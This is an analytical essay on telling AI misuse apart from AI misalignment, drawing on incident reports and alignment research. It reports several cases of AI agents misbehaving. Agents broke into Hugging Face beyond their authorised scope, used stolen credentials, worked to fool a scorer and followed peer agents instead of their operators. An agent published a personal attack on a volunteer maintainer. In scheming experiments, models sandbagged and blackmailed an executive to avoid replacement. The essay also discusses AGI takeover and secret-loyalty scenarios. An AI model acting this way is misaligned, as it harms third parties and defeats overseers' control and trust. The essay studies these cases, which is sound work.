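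Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more cases, from operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of its cyber cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the groups.

Two of the cases involve standing goals. A Russian-speaking espionage operator, whom Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard, ran much of the operation through automated workflows and stepped in mostly to revise their written instructions. A Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, saved its target lists and standing instructions between sessions. Thirteen of its agents collected public military and government material on a schedule, and some of the work continued while their owners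 were away. The shop owner could set up his agent in much the same way.

Not all of these people were highly skilled. Anthropic describes criminals who gave an AI a general aim, such as extracting data from a wide range of targets, and who often didn't understand the systems it entered for them. In a separate study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that orchestration now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. That fits the idea of a bundle in which the person mainly contributes a goal and a set-up. But Anthropic chose the cases in the September report as the most notable and novel it had seen, so they can't show how common this is. All of the evidence also comes from a company describing customers of its own product.

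### Alignment as a condition of misuse

An agent that ignored its owner would be useless for a smear campaign. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) write in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, "Misuse presupposes a kind of alignment", by which they mean alignment between what the AI brings about and its user's nefarious interests. They treat alignment in general as a relation among the AI, its users, its developers and society.

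How much the claim implies depends on how alignment is defined. If alignment only requires that the results suit the user, the claim is true but uninformative, since a burglar's crowbar also meets that condition. If it requires the AI to be trying to do what the user wants, as in Paul Christiano's definition, then GTG-1002 is evidence against the claim. Claude was apparently trying to help with a security test, which its operators did not want, and the misuse went ahead anyway. The operators needed something between the two, a model that reliably carried out instructions over many steps, whatever it believed the instructions were for.

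Like the obedient agent in variant A, a model that refuses is aligned or misaligned depending on whose wishes one considers. Suppose the owner orders the fake reviews and the agent declines to write them. The agent is misaligned with the owner, because it isn't trying to produce the reviews he wants, but aligned with its developer, which trained it to turn down such requests. In the Mexican case, Claude was aligned with its developer rather than its user while it was warning the hacker, and this reversed when it gave in later in the same conversation.

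Counting a refusal as user alignment because it could keep the owner out of court stretches the idea a long way. Clatterbuck and colleagues use a definition on which an AI is aligned with a user when it benefits the user, when asked to, in the way the user expects. The owner neither asked for nor expected a refusal. By contrast, a model that refused to write an honest bad review would probably be misaligned with both the user and its developer, who presumably doesn't want it to refuse harmless work.

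Developers can partly choose how far an agent defers to its user. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast a proxy agent, which copies the user's attitude to risk, with an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude the developer sets or narrowly limits. Because a proxy for a reckless person will be reckless, they think developers can reduce misuse by building agents that don't defer to users completely, though these agents will fit some users less well.

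"We should make AI more aligned" is ambiguous because AI can be aligned with different people. Aligning a model more closely with whoever gives it instructions makes it more useful to a criminal, while aligning it more closely with its developer makes it less useful to him if the developer objects to crime.

### Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply this problem to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that is better than humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities. As a first approximation, they call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want.

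On one horn of their dilemma, AGI turns out misaligned. It pursues goals that its designers didn't intend, and it takes over because it is capable enough to dominate humanity and domination would help with almost any goal. On the other horn, AGI turns out aligned and does what certain people want, which gives those people the same power that the misaligned system would have held. They could seize control openly, covertly, or by manipulating populations into accepting them as leaders. If many people have access, any one of them could try.

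Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss two objections to the takeover horn. One, which they take from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, is that extreme power may serve a goal no better than moderate power does. The other is that a system might do better with means designed for its particular goal, since trying to disempower humanity has downsides. They reply that these downsides would be small for a sufficiently superior AGI. They add that many goals are open-ended. "Maximise pleasure", unlike "have fun tonight", has no limit in time or space, and extreme resources would help with it. A system that has a better direct means might also still seek power. Drinking water may be the most important thing a person does to stay alive, but people also look after their health in other ways.

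The other objection is that AGI may not maximise anything. Training might instead produce competing habits that particular situations trigger. The reply is that a system trained this way can still learn to plan, and a system that plans will notice that power is useful. Even if it doesn't learn to plan, training favours useful habits, and grabbing power may be one of them.

The replies are reasonable but establish little. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their discussion speculative and claim only that the argument for takeover is credible given the current state of research. They also concede that systems without coherent goals, or with goals that have a natural end, may be less prone to extreme power-seeking. If so, a system could be somewhat misaligned without being very likely to take over.

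An aligned AGI need not be open to misuse. It can be aligned with a larger group than its operators, in which case it would not simply do what they want. If that group included every being whose interests count morally, there would be nobody outside it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to take over while still being hard to turn against people. But partial alignment might instead do little to prevent takeover and still allow a single catastrophic act of misuse.

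The proposal to include everyone depends on the AI weighing everyone's interests together. If any member of the group can direct the system alone, that member can use it against the rest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that in practice various people may overwrite a system's goals with their own, so even the members of a very inclusive group would be at risk. They replace the dilemma with a tradeoff whose size is an empirical question.

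### Friederich's case against intent alignment

The misuse horn draws heavily on the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argued in 2023 that liberal democracies should not aim for AGI that is intent-aligned in Christiano's sense, meaning that it tries to do whatever its operators want. In his view, its intelligence would give those operators enormous power. They could use the AGI as a weapon more precise than a nuclear arsenal, or use surveillance and military superiority to make a dictatorship permanent. A dictator might also hand the system more and more authority until it was in charge, which is the outcome alignment was supposed to prevent.

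Friederich claims that some catastrophic misuse is probable over time and perhaps inevitable, because power changes people and operators get replaced, though he doesn't claim that any one of these scenarios is likely. He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between transition risks and state risks. Misaligned AGI mainly creates a transition risk, which is high at first and falls towards zero once people know how to align such systems, while aligned AGI mainly creates a state risk, which lasts as long as the systems exist.

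A state risk is troubling because it accumulates. If the chance of catastrophic misuse in any given year is *p*, and it stays the same, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented figure of 1 per cent a year, that is about 63 per cent over a century. But if later institutions keep cutting the yearly risk quickly enough, the total can stay well below certainty however long the systems last, so the argument depends on whether checks on the operators can improve.

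Friederich doubts that political safeguards can prevent the misuse of an obedient AGI. Several operators might hold one another in check, but he thinks this balance could be unstable, partly because hostile use of AGI has no threshold as clear as the use of a nuclear weapon. Democracies could ban AGI, but they would struggle to define what they were banning, enforcement would be intrusive, and developers elsewhere could carry on. They could instead allow only elected leaders to use it, under strict rules, but an AGI that obeys the leader would not resist when the leader broke those rules. Friederich compares such an AGI to an army that puts the leader's wishes above the constitution.

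Friederich tentatively proposes that AGI should be unaligned in a particular way. It would belong to society across generations, somewhat as academia or a constitutional court does, and it would resist capture by any individual. This addresses the misuse problem but revives the takeover problem. A system that can fend off a would-be dictator needs some goals and resilience of its own, and it might also fend off people trying to correct a mistake in it. His proposal therefore seems to me to accept the risk of takeover rather than escape the dilemma.

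### Fixed goals and goals that follow the operator

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish two ways an AI can be aligned with a person, though the two look identical at first. A system is statically aligned if its goals currently match the person's, whatever happens to the person's goals later. It is dynamically aligned if its goals keep matching the person's goals as those change, perhaps because it wants to do whatever the person wants at the time.

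In variant D, an agent that wants the rival ruined is statically aligned with the owner, and one that would stop when he told it to is dynamically aligned. So dynamic alignment is safer for the owner, but unless he calls off the attack, it is more dangerous for his victims, because he can revise the plan, react to setbacks and give the agent a new victim next week. The GTG-1002 operators depended on something like dynamic alignment when they approved each campaign stage by stage, which would have been pointless if the agent hadn't adjusted to their decisions.

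For these reasons, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think dynamic alignment carries more misuse risk and static alignment more takeover risk. Corrigibility, which means letting people correct or redirect a system, is something many safety researchers want, but it also carries misuse risk. A system that accepts correction from its rightful overseers may accept it from anyone who gets into their position.

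A statically aligned system can still be misused, though. A person whose harmful plan never changes doesn't need an agent that can adopt new goals, and may need it to carry out only one catastrophic act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open whether current training produces static or dynamic alignment. Training a model to follow arbitrary instructions looks dynamic, while training it to match fixed preferences about its behaviour looks static.

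### The verdict on current techniques

One argument against current alignment techniques starts from the observation that a model without any alignment training is hard to misuse on a large scale, because its behaviour is neither predictable nor useful enough. Alignment training makes the model more predictable and useful for honest customers, but also for people who want to misuse it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look mainly at two families of techniques. In learning from feedback, people or another model compare a system's outputs, and training pushes it towards the preferred ones. Developers usually aim for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Representation engineering changes the model's internal activity directly, and can make it more honest or less so. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to someone with bad intentions. Harmlessness training works against that,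 but users find ways around it, and a tiny amount of further training can undo it.

Claude's made-up results slowed the attackers in the GTG-1002 campaign, so a more honest Claude would have been a better tool for them. Some of the errors may have come from limited ability rather than dishonesty, but a more capable Claude would also have helped them.

Who can abuse a technique depends on the access it requires. Anyone who can use a model can try to talk it out of its refusals. Retraining it takes fine-tuning access, and representation engineering takes access to the model's internals, which only the developer has unless the weights are public or stolen. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method, learning from feedback that a model supplies, could make harmful systems easier to train.

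Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques, to the extent that they work, probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They make an exception for research on robustness, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs. They call the matter "necessarily speculative" and note that they examined only a few techniques.

Whether training a model to be helpful and harmless raises misuse risk depends on the comparison. It probably does raise the risk compared with a raw model that can barely hold a conversation. It lowers the risk compared with a model trained only to be helpful, and this second comparison is closer to the choice a company selling a product faces. The disagreement then comes down to how well refusals withstand attempts to get around them. The Mexican case is a bad sign, since the model objected and the hacker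 got past its objection.

A very capable agent might resist misuse better than today's models because it would be harder to fool. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take this possibility seriously, but they point out that the developer must have given the agent a firm goal of resisting misuse, and few customers want an assistant that resists them.

### When the harmful goal comes from the developer

The discussion so far assumes that developers don't want their models to do harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call misuse by designers the most straightforward scenario, because designers can use alignment techniques to give a system whatever goals they like. They observe that GPT-4 resisted harmful requests even from its own designers, but they consider this arrangement unstable because it depends on the designers' good will or on tight control over them. A government or dictator could also force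 the designers to cooperate, and anyone who stole the weights would be in much the same position as the designers.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more broadly capable than humans would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. A leader who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him no longer needs to win over human supporters. Someone with exclusive access to superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion or hacking could use it to build up power until a coup was possible.

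Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe secret loyalties. The head of an AI project could have its systems trained to serve him while appearing to serve their customers. Their example is military robots that pass their security tests and carry out a coup after the army deploys them. The argument is about what systems that don't exist yet would make possible, and it isn't evidence that anyone has tried this.

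Open loyalty is a simple case of a harmful goal carried out faithfully, because the leader gives an order and the AI carries it out. An AI that refused to fire on a parliament would be misaligned with the leader but aligned with everyone the constitution protects, just as a soldier who refused would be disloyal to the leader but loyal to the constitution. Secret loyalty is stranger, because the army that operates the robots gives them lawful orders without knowing that they also have another goal. Someone gave them that goal in training, months or years earlier, and never has to type a prompt.

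Google DeepMind's definition of misuse, in which a user causes harm against the developer's intent, doesn't fit this case. If the whole company backs the plan, the developer intended the coup, so it is neither misuse nor misalignment. If one employee secretly plants the loyalty, the coup does go against the developer's intent. But the employee isn't a user in the ordinary sense, and the robots knowingly cause harm that their developer didn't want. By the letter of the definitions, this is misalignment, oddly, even though the robots do what a person trained them to do.

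The other tests do somewhat better. Judged by the operator's intent, the robots are misaligned with the army. This is true and useful for the army to know, but the word "misaligned" doesn't indicate that anyone planned it. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the coup is misuse because someone intentionally compromised the robots. This seems right, and it follows from the rule because the rule covers malice anywhere in the system, not only in the user.

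An investigator would find it hard to apply any of these labels, because a robot that an employee trained to turn on its own army might behave the same way during the attack as one that did so because its training accidentally went wrong. The difference would lie in the training data, the records of who changed it, and who ended up holding power.

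## An acceptable goal pursued by harmful means

Few people would object to a shop owner who wants more revenue. In variant B his goal still leads to a threat, because he states only the goal and leaves the agent to choose the means. Most of the means he would rule out seem too obvious to write down, and a complete list would take longer than doing the work himself. The agent takes a harmful step when the step looks useful, its tools permit it, and neither its instructions nor its training prevents it.

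An agent may break a written limit that it has read and understood, and this seems most likely when the goal can't be reached within the limit. If the owner asks for 10% more revenue but forbids price rises, advertising and new products, he has probably asked for something impossible without realizing it, and would want the agent to tell him. Whether it does depends a good deal on whether its training rewarded giving up on impossible tasks.

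### A changed objective or an improper step

An agent that oversteps may still be pursuing its owner's goal, or it may have adopted another one. In *Position*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) propose a separate check for each possibility. Task Alignment concerns whether someone with the authority to do so approved the agent's overall objective. Action Alignment concerns whether each step is consistent with pursuing that objective. In their example, an agent that may order groceries within a weekly budget buys an expensive blender. The same purchase could be an improper step by an agent still shopping for groceries, or the result of its objective changing from groceries to shopping in general.

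An agent can also widen its task without changing the objective. Siu and colleagues allow an agent fixing a login bug to update a related security library. They object when a support agent investigating why one person can't log in decides that the password policy is at fault and starts changing the password rules for other people in the organisation.

Siu and colleagues describe Action Alignment as a check on whether an action serves the current objective. If "serves" only means "helps", the threat in variant B passes, since higher prices at the rival would raise the owner's revenue. Deleting the production database would pass too, yet they count it as a violation. So the check is about what the objective authorises, and someone has to work out from one sentence about revenue what its author would have allowed.

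The action alone doesn't show whether the means are harmful. One member of the team went through all 45 hostile instructions in two agent-security benchmarks and found a plausible innocent context for each. Moving $30,000 in instalments of under $10,000 looks like an attempt to avoid scrutiny, but a house buyer might do it to stay under a daily transfer limit.

A step that serves an unauthorised objective can still pass the Action Alignment check, so Siu and colleagues want both checks used together. They concede that telling the two failures apart requires some inference about what the agent is after, but they consider this tractable. In variant B, the threatening email could come from an agent that wants revenue or from one that has come to want the rival gone, but only the first should lose interest in the rival once revenue recovers.

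### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was both developer and operator, since it had trained the models and set them to work. It gave each agent a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. The authorised goal therefore included a break-in, but only into the specified target and through the specified flaw. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the instructions made this clear and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI also meant the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet.

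About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack. OpenAI found that they gained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's makers estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks, the specified flaw can't be used to retrieve the flag. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and the more reasoning OpenAI allowed them, the more likely they were to join the board. Their goal conflicted with their written limits, much as the owner's would if he asked for growth and forbade every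 way of achieving it.

Training had pushed in the same direction. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site that offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed its time, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. In effect, OpenAI had supplied two goals. The prompt asked for the flag by a particular route, while the rewards had often favoured any route that worked.

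The tests also lacked several things that might have stopped the agents. OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards it applies to its products, in order to measure their maximum capabilities, and its system for monitoring models' reasoning didn't cover the tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that monitoring would have given more than a day's warning before the break-in. Staff had traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run as early as 27 June, but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate can be more than a hundred times lower with the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. If that figure holds up outside OpenAI's own test, much of what normally limits these models' choice of means comes from the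 system prompt and software around them.

### Answer keys or the scorer

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, so they already had the string they were supposed to submit. But they had read the paper on the benchmark and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They started several joint projects to fool or tamper with that scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of them. METR thinks the main motive for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

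The count behind this claim comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 joined mainly for the scorer, and about 30 mainly for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Almost all expressed some interest in the scorer, and 89 also expressed interest in solutions. These numbers are uncertain because AI agents did the sorting, METR had no time to check it closely, and METR found that the two motives often overlapped. The sorting agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it.

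OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver, but acknowledges that reasoning about the grader kept many agents going after they had the flag. METR's account differs mostly in emphasis, and it better explains why agents that already had their flags carried on. The attack was also pointless even for the agents' own purposes, because the scorer they feared didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the benchmark never checked how an agent got its flag.

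An agent's motive helps show whether its objective had changed. An agent looking for an answer key is still trying to answer the question, though by forbidden means, so its objective is arguably intact. An agent studying the scorer wants to pass whether or not it has done the task, which is not what OpenAI asked for. But passing may have been its objective from the start. The models had learned similar ways of gaming their tasks during training, so for many of these agents, nothing may have changed in July. In that case, the objective they pursued would have differed from the one in the prompt all along, and the difference would have shown only when the task couldn't be done.

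Other agents did take up a new objective. Some risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. One noted in its reasoning that the task had been an exploit challenge and "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals among the causes of the incident. METR's transcripts suggest that several of the volunteers gave up less than it seems, because they believed the scorer would fail them anyway. Even so, an agent that ruins its own test to help other agents with theirs is no longer pursuing the task OpenAI gave it. The incident therefore contains both of the failures that Siu and colleagues distinguish, in different agents and perhaps in the same agent at different times.

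On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced a "security incident during model evaluation". By late August it was describing misaligned behaviour and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers didn't intend. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the August findings, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. No party to the case has called it misuse, and it would count as misuse under at most one of the definitions in the second section. Chen and colleagues count harm as misuse if somebody has intentionally compromised the agent, and OpenAI deliberately ran these models without their usual safeguards. Treating that as compromising the agent seems too loose a reading, because METR understood that neither was a "helpful-only" model, meaning one trained without refusals, and nobody had tried to make them attack a third party.

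### What the agents believed they were allowed to do

In July, early coverage in Fortune (2026) reported that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

Carreira's observation is better supported than the claim about knowledge. METR read the agents' reasoning a month later and found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Caution didn't imply that an agent thought it had permission. One decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the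 ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials.

Some agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that saw others gaining control of Hugging Face's machines, called this "clearly unethical" and did not take part. METR found that such objections rarely changed much. More than 90 per cent of the agents present on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

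In the most puzzling case, it is unclear whether the agent knew it lacked permission. The agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems when it reasoned that its instructions were to exploit its target, not an outside company, and it paused. Then another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. By then it may have believed it had permission, but the message came from another test subject with no more authority than it had, and it had correctly stated the limits of its instructions shortly before. The "GO" fails Siu and colleagues' third check, Source Authorization, which tests whether the source of a command has any right to issue it. METR notes that agents may have taken requests from their peers as instructions, and that training them to collaborate could explain this, though it didn't investigate.

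A mistaken belief about permission can also come from the people running a test. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In a test of hacking ability, the testers supply the goal and authorise attacks on practice targets, but these models attacked real ones. If the tests were misconfigured, at least part of the fault lies with the set-up, though the models may still have been able to tell that the targets were real. A model might believe that everything it can reach is part of the exercise, because the testers told it so or because nothing suggested otherwise. Or it might notice signs of a real business, such as customer records or live traffic, and continue.

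The definitions handle a sincere mistake differently:

- On Paul Christiano's test the model is aligned, because it is trying to do what the testers want and is wrong about the facts.
- Google DeepMind's definitions depend on where the false belief came from. If training produced it, as with the insider-trading system, the model is misaligned. A false belief produced by a faulty test lies outside the model, and the harm would probably count as a mistake, unless the model had enough information to see through the set-up.
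- For Siu and colleagues the belief makes no difference. An objective also violates Task Alignment if the person requesting it lacks the authority to authorise it, and no tester has authority over a stranger's servers.

Siu and colleagues point out that a perfectly aligned model still violates security if it treats untrusted text as a command from its user. Whether someone gave permission is a fact about people and their rights, while alignment, on most definitions, concerns what the model is trying to do. An honest mistake about permission can therefore be a violation without being misalignment.

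The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in its own cyber tests, spread over 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent). A definition based on a model's propensity needs rates like this as evidence. But "unsanctioned" means only that nobody had allowed the action, so a count of such actions can include both an agent that misread its instructions and one that ignored them.

Separating those two requires evidence of what an agent believed, which even full transcripts don't always provide. In the Hugging Face case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious changes to a private code repository under an innocuous description. METR's first AI analyst summarised the episode without making clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent may have had the owner's approval as far as it knew. METR's researchers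 considered the behaviour straightforwardly malicious and deceptive, and worried that the AI analysts were adopting the perspective of whichever agent's transcript they were reading.

### An agent with instructions not to stand down

Unlike the OpenAI agents, which broke clearly written limits, an agent called MJ Rathbun did harm in February 2026 under loose limits. It had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its blog. Shambaugh describes the incident in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which also reprints the account that the agent's anonymous operator later gave.

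The operator told the agent to find bugs in open-source scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes, a goal few would object to. The operator also told it to keep a blog, so that they could follow its work without receiving messages. They supervised it mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent was therefore authorised to write code, publish posts and answer critics at its own discretion, but the agent itself chose to make a person the subject of a post.

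The agent's standing instructions, in a file named SOUL.md, called it a "scientific programming God". They told it to have strong opinions, push back when necessary, and not let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. One heading read "Don't stand down", which is close to variant C's "never back down". Under "The Only Real Rule", the instructions prohibited being an "asshole" or leaking private information and called everything else "fair game".

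A personal attack on a volunteer who declined some code seems to break even that one rule. But an agent that mistook the rejection for bullying could interpret the rest of the file as an instruction to retaliate, and the file contained no example of when to stop pushing back. Shambaugh quotes a commentator who called the configuration very tame because nobody had told the agent to be malicious. Each line is tame on its own, but together the lines describe a character who would take rejection badly.

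It isn't certain who wrote the combative lines. The standard version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and this version stated that the file was the agent's to evolve and that the agent should tell the user about any change. The operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" or a line about championing free speech was added or changed. Shambaugh points out that some lines sound distinctly human, including one in the free-speech passage that misspells "amendment". If the operator wrote the combative lines, the case is very like variant C, including the unread output. If the agent wrote them, it loosened its own limits, though the person who was supposed to set those limits had invited it to revise the file.

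Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the piece without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. His main evidence is a record of the agent's activity. He reports in an earlier post on The Shamblog that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This makes a human impostor unlikely. It is weaker evidence against human direction, because the operator would have needed to send only one short message, at any time. The evidence that the operator did not direct the attack is mainly that the operator denies it, that there was no reason to expect the post to spread, and that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else.

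The operator's account is unclear about whether they told the system what to say. Between denying that they ordered an attack and denying that they read the post beforehand, they write, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". They probably left out a "not", since everything around the sentence describes minimal involvement. But if the sentence is accurate as written, the case looks less like carelessness and more like misuse.

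Shambaugh calls the case misaligned AI behaviour, while the operator calls the whole project a social experiment. In a comment, the agent rejected the idea that its operator was responsible in the way a boss is. It argued, contrary to what most people would say, that a boss who says "don't do that again" after the fact bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand. The agent also claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against giving much weight to anything in the comment.

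The developer's-intent test has an unusual difficulty here because there was no single developer. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no company would have the full picture. All of those companies may well object to their models writing personal attacks, in which case this still counts as misalignment under the test. But it would be hard to establish which model wrote the piece, or whether the same model also wrote the lines in SOUL.md that encouraged it.

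Shambaugh thinks the exact explanation matters little, because he sees it as bad news whether someone can now easily produce untraceable targeted harassment or software that meets an obstacle may attack the person in its way. That seems right for the person under attack, but the explanation matters a great deal for deciding between misuse and misalignment. The answer also depends on which point in time is being judged. When the agent told the operator about the bad reaction to its post, they replied only that it should act more professionally. They kept it running for six days after publication and haven't explained why. Ignorance could excuse the operator up to that report, but afterwards they knew what the agent had done with its freedom and didn't restrict it.

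## Experiments that give a model its goal

In the Rathbun case, nobody can establish who wrote some of the agent's instructions. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher writes the goal, but their results can be hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher gives a model a goal and sets up the situation so that only a harmful act will achieve it, and the model commits the act. This might show misalignment, since the model was willing to hurt somebody to achieve a goal, but it might also show obedience, since the researcher told the model to pursue that goal.

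If the shop owner's agent threatens the rival because it is following his instructions, he can probably prevent the threats by writing better ones. Better instructions won't help much if the agent would make threats whatever he wrote. A single harmful run can't show which is the case, so the comparison runs matter more than the headline rate of harmful runs.

### Apollo's "at all costs"

In December 2024 Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. Scheming means pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. In one of their set-ups, they gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it, "Nothing else matters. Make sure you achieve YOUR goal at all costs." The model then came across information suggesting that its developers wanted something incompatible,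 and had a chance to protect its goal by, for instance, disabling an oversight mechanism. Meinke and colleagues reported that five models were capable of scheming in this way: OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Whether the transport model is misaligned depends on which of its instructions represents the wishes of the people it answers to. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), which has several Apollo authors, defines misalignment as a discrepancy between an AI system's objectives and those its developers intended. The transport model fits this definition because it has read that its developers want something other than the goal it was given. But the experimenters wrote both the goal and the developers' supposed wishes, and they told the model in the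 strongest terms to follow the goal. Balesni and colleagues deliberately extended "scheming" to cover goals that a model picks up from its prompt, whereas earlier writers had mostly used the word for a strategy that a model might use during training. They also concede that the most worrying schemers would probably have goals that stay the same across conversations, and that without that consistency the threat would be more local and easier to contain.

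Meinke and colleagues also ran versions without the insistent wording, and models then schemed only rarely. The most interesting exception was deliberate underperformance. In the basic version of that test, a model with the goal of advancing mathematical research learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right, and it did worse than it otherwise would have. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes underperformed in order to be helpful, a goal that came from its training and not from the prompt. Obedience to the experimenter doesn't explain this behavior, which looks more like a model pursuing its developer's goal by unsanctioned means.

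In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare such studies to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those attempts collapsed after Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee and found that its trainers had been unknowingly prompting its signs. Summerfield and colleagues don't dismiss the risk of scheming, but they ask researchers to use proper control conditions, rely less on anecdote and talk less about what a model wants. They also distinguish capability from propensity. If a model schemes when told to pursue a goal at all costs, that shows it can scheme, but it is much weaker evidence that it tends to, because an instruction like "Nothing else matters" is a far more explicit cue than anything Terrace's trainers gave.

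### Blackmail to avoid replacement

*Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in June 2025, also started much of this work. They put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the agent learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96 per cent of runs.

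Lynch and colleagues separately varied whether the company's new direction contradicted the goal in the agent's system prompt and whether the agent was threatened with replacement. Either condition alone led to harmful behaviour in many models, and with neither present the models almost never misbehaved. The runs with only the threat are the most relevant to whether the models were simply obeying a goal they had been given, because the researchers gave the agent no explicit goal and told it that its replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail.

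That is evidence against the obedience reading, but the models' reasoning was muddled. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, some invented rules permitting it, and others argued that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Lynch and colleagues suspected a mixture of an inherent desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up. An agent that blackmails an executive because it sincerely thinks the company needs it is making a terrible mistake on the company's behalf, and it might count as aligned under Christiano's definition.

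They also reported that explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it treated the scenario as real in its reasoning than when it suspected a test. They acknowledged that the scenarios were contrived and that they knew of no such case in actual use.

A later explanation from Anthropic fits neither reading neatly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Claude 4's training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training, nearly all of which had been ordinary chat without tools. In situations this training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on. It treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would.

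Two findings support this account. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also lowered the rate of misbehaviour, even though none of the stories targeted the test scenarios. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, the agent's goal matters partly because it suggests what kind of story the agent is in, and "achieve YOUR goal at all costs" suggests a familiar kind.

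### What later models do

As Anthropic's first remedy, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined a temptation very similar to those in the tests. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime), the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the transcripts also contained explicit reasoning about ethics. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, worked as well as the transcripts with ethical reasoning.

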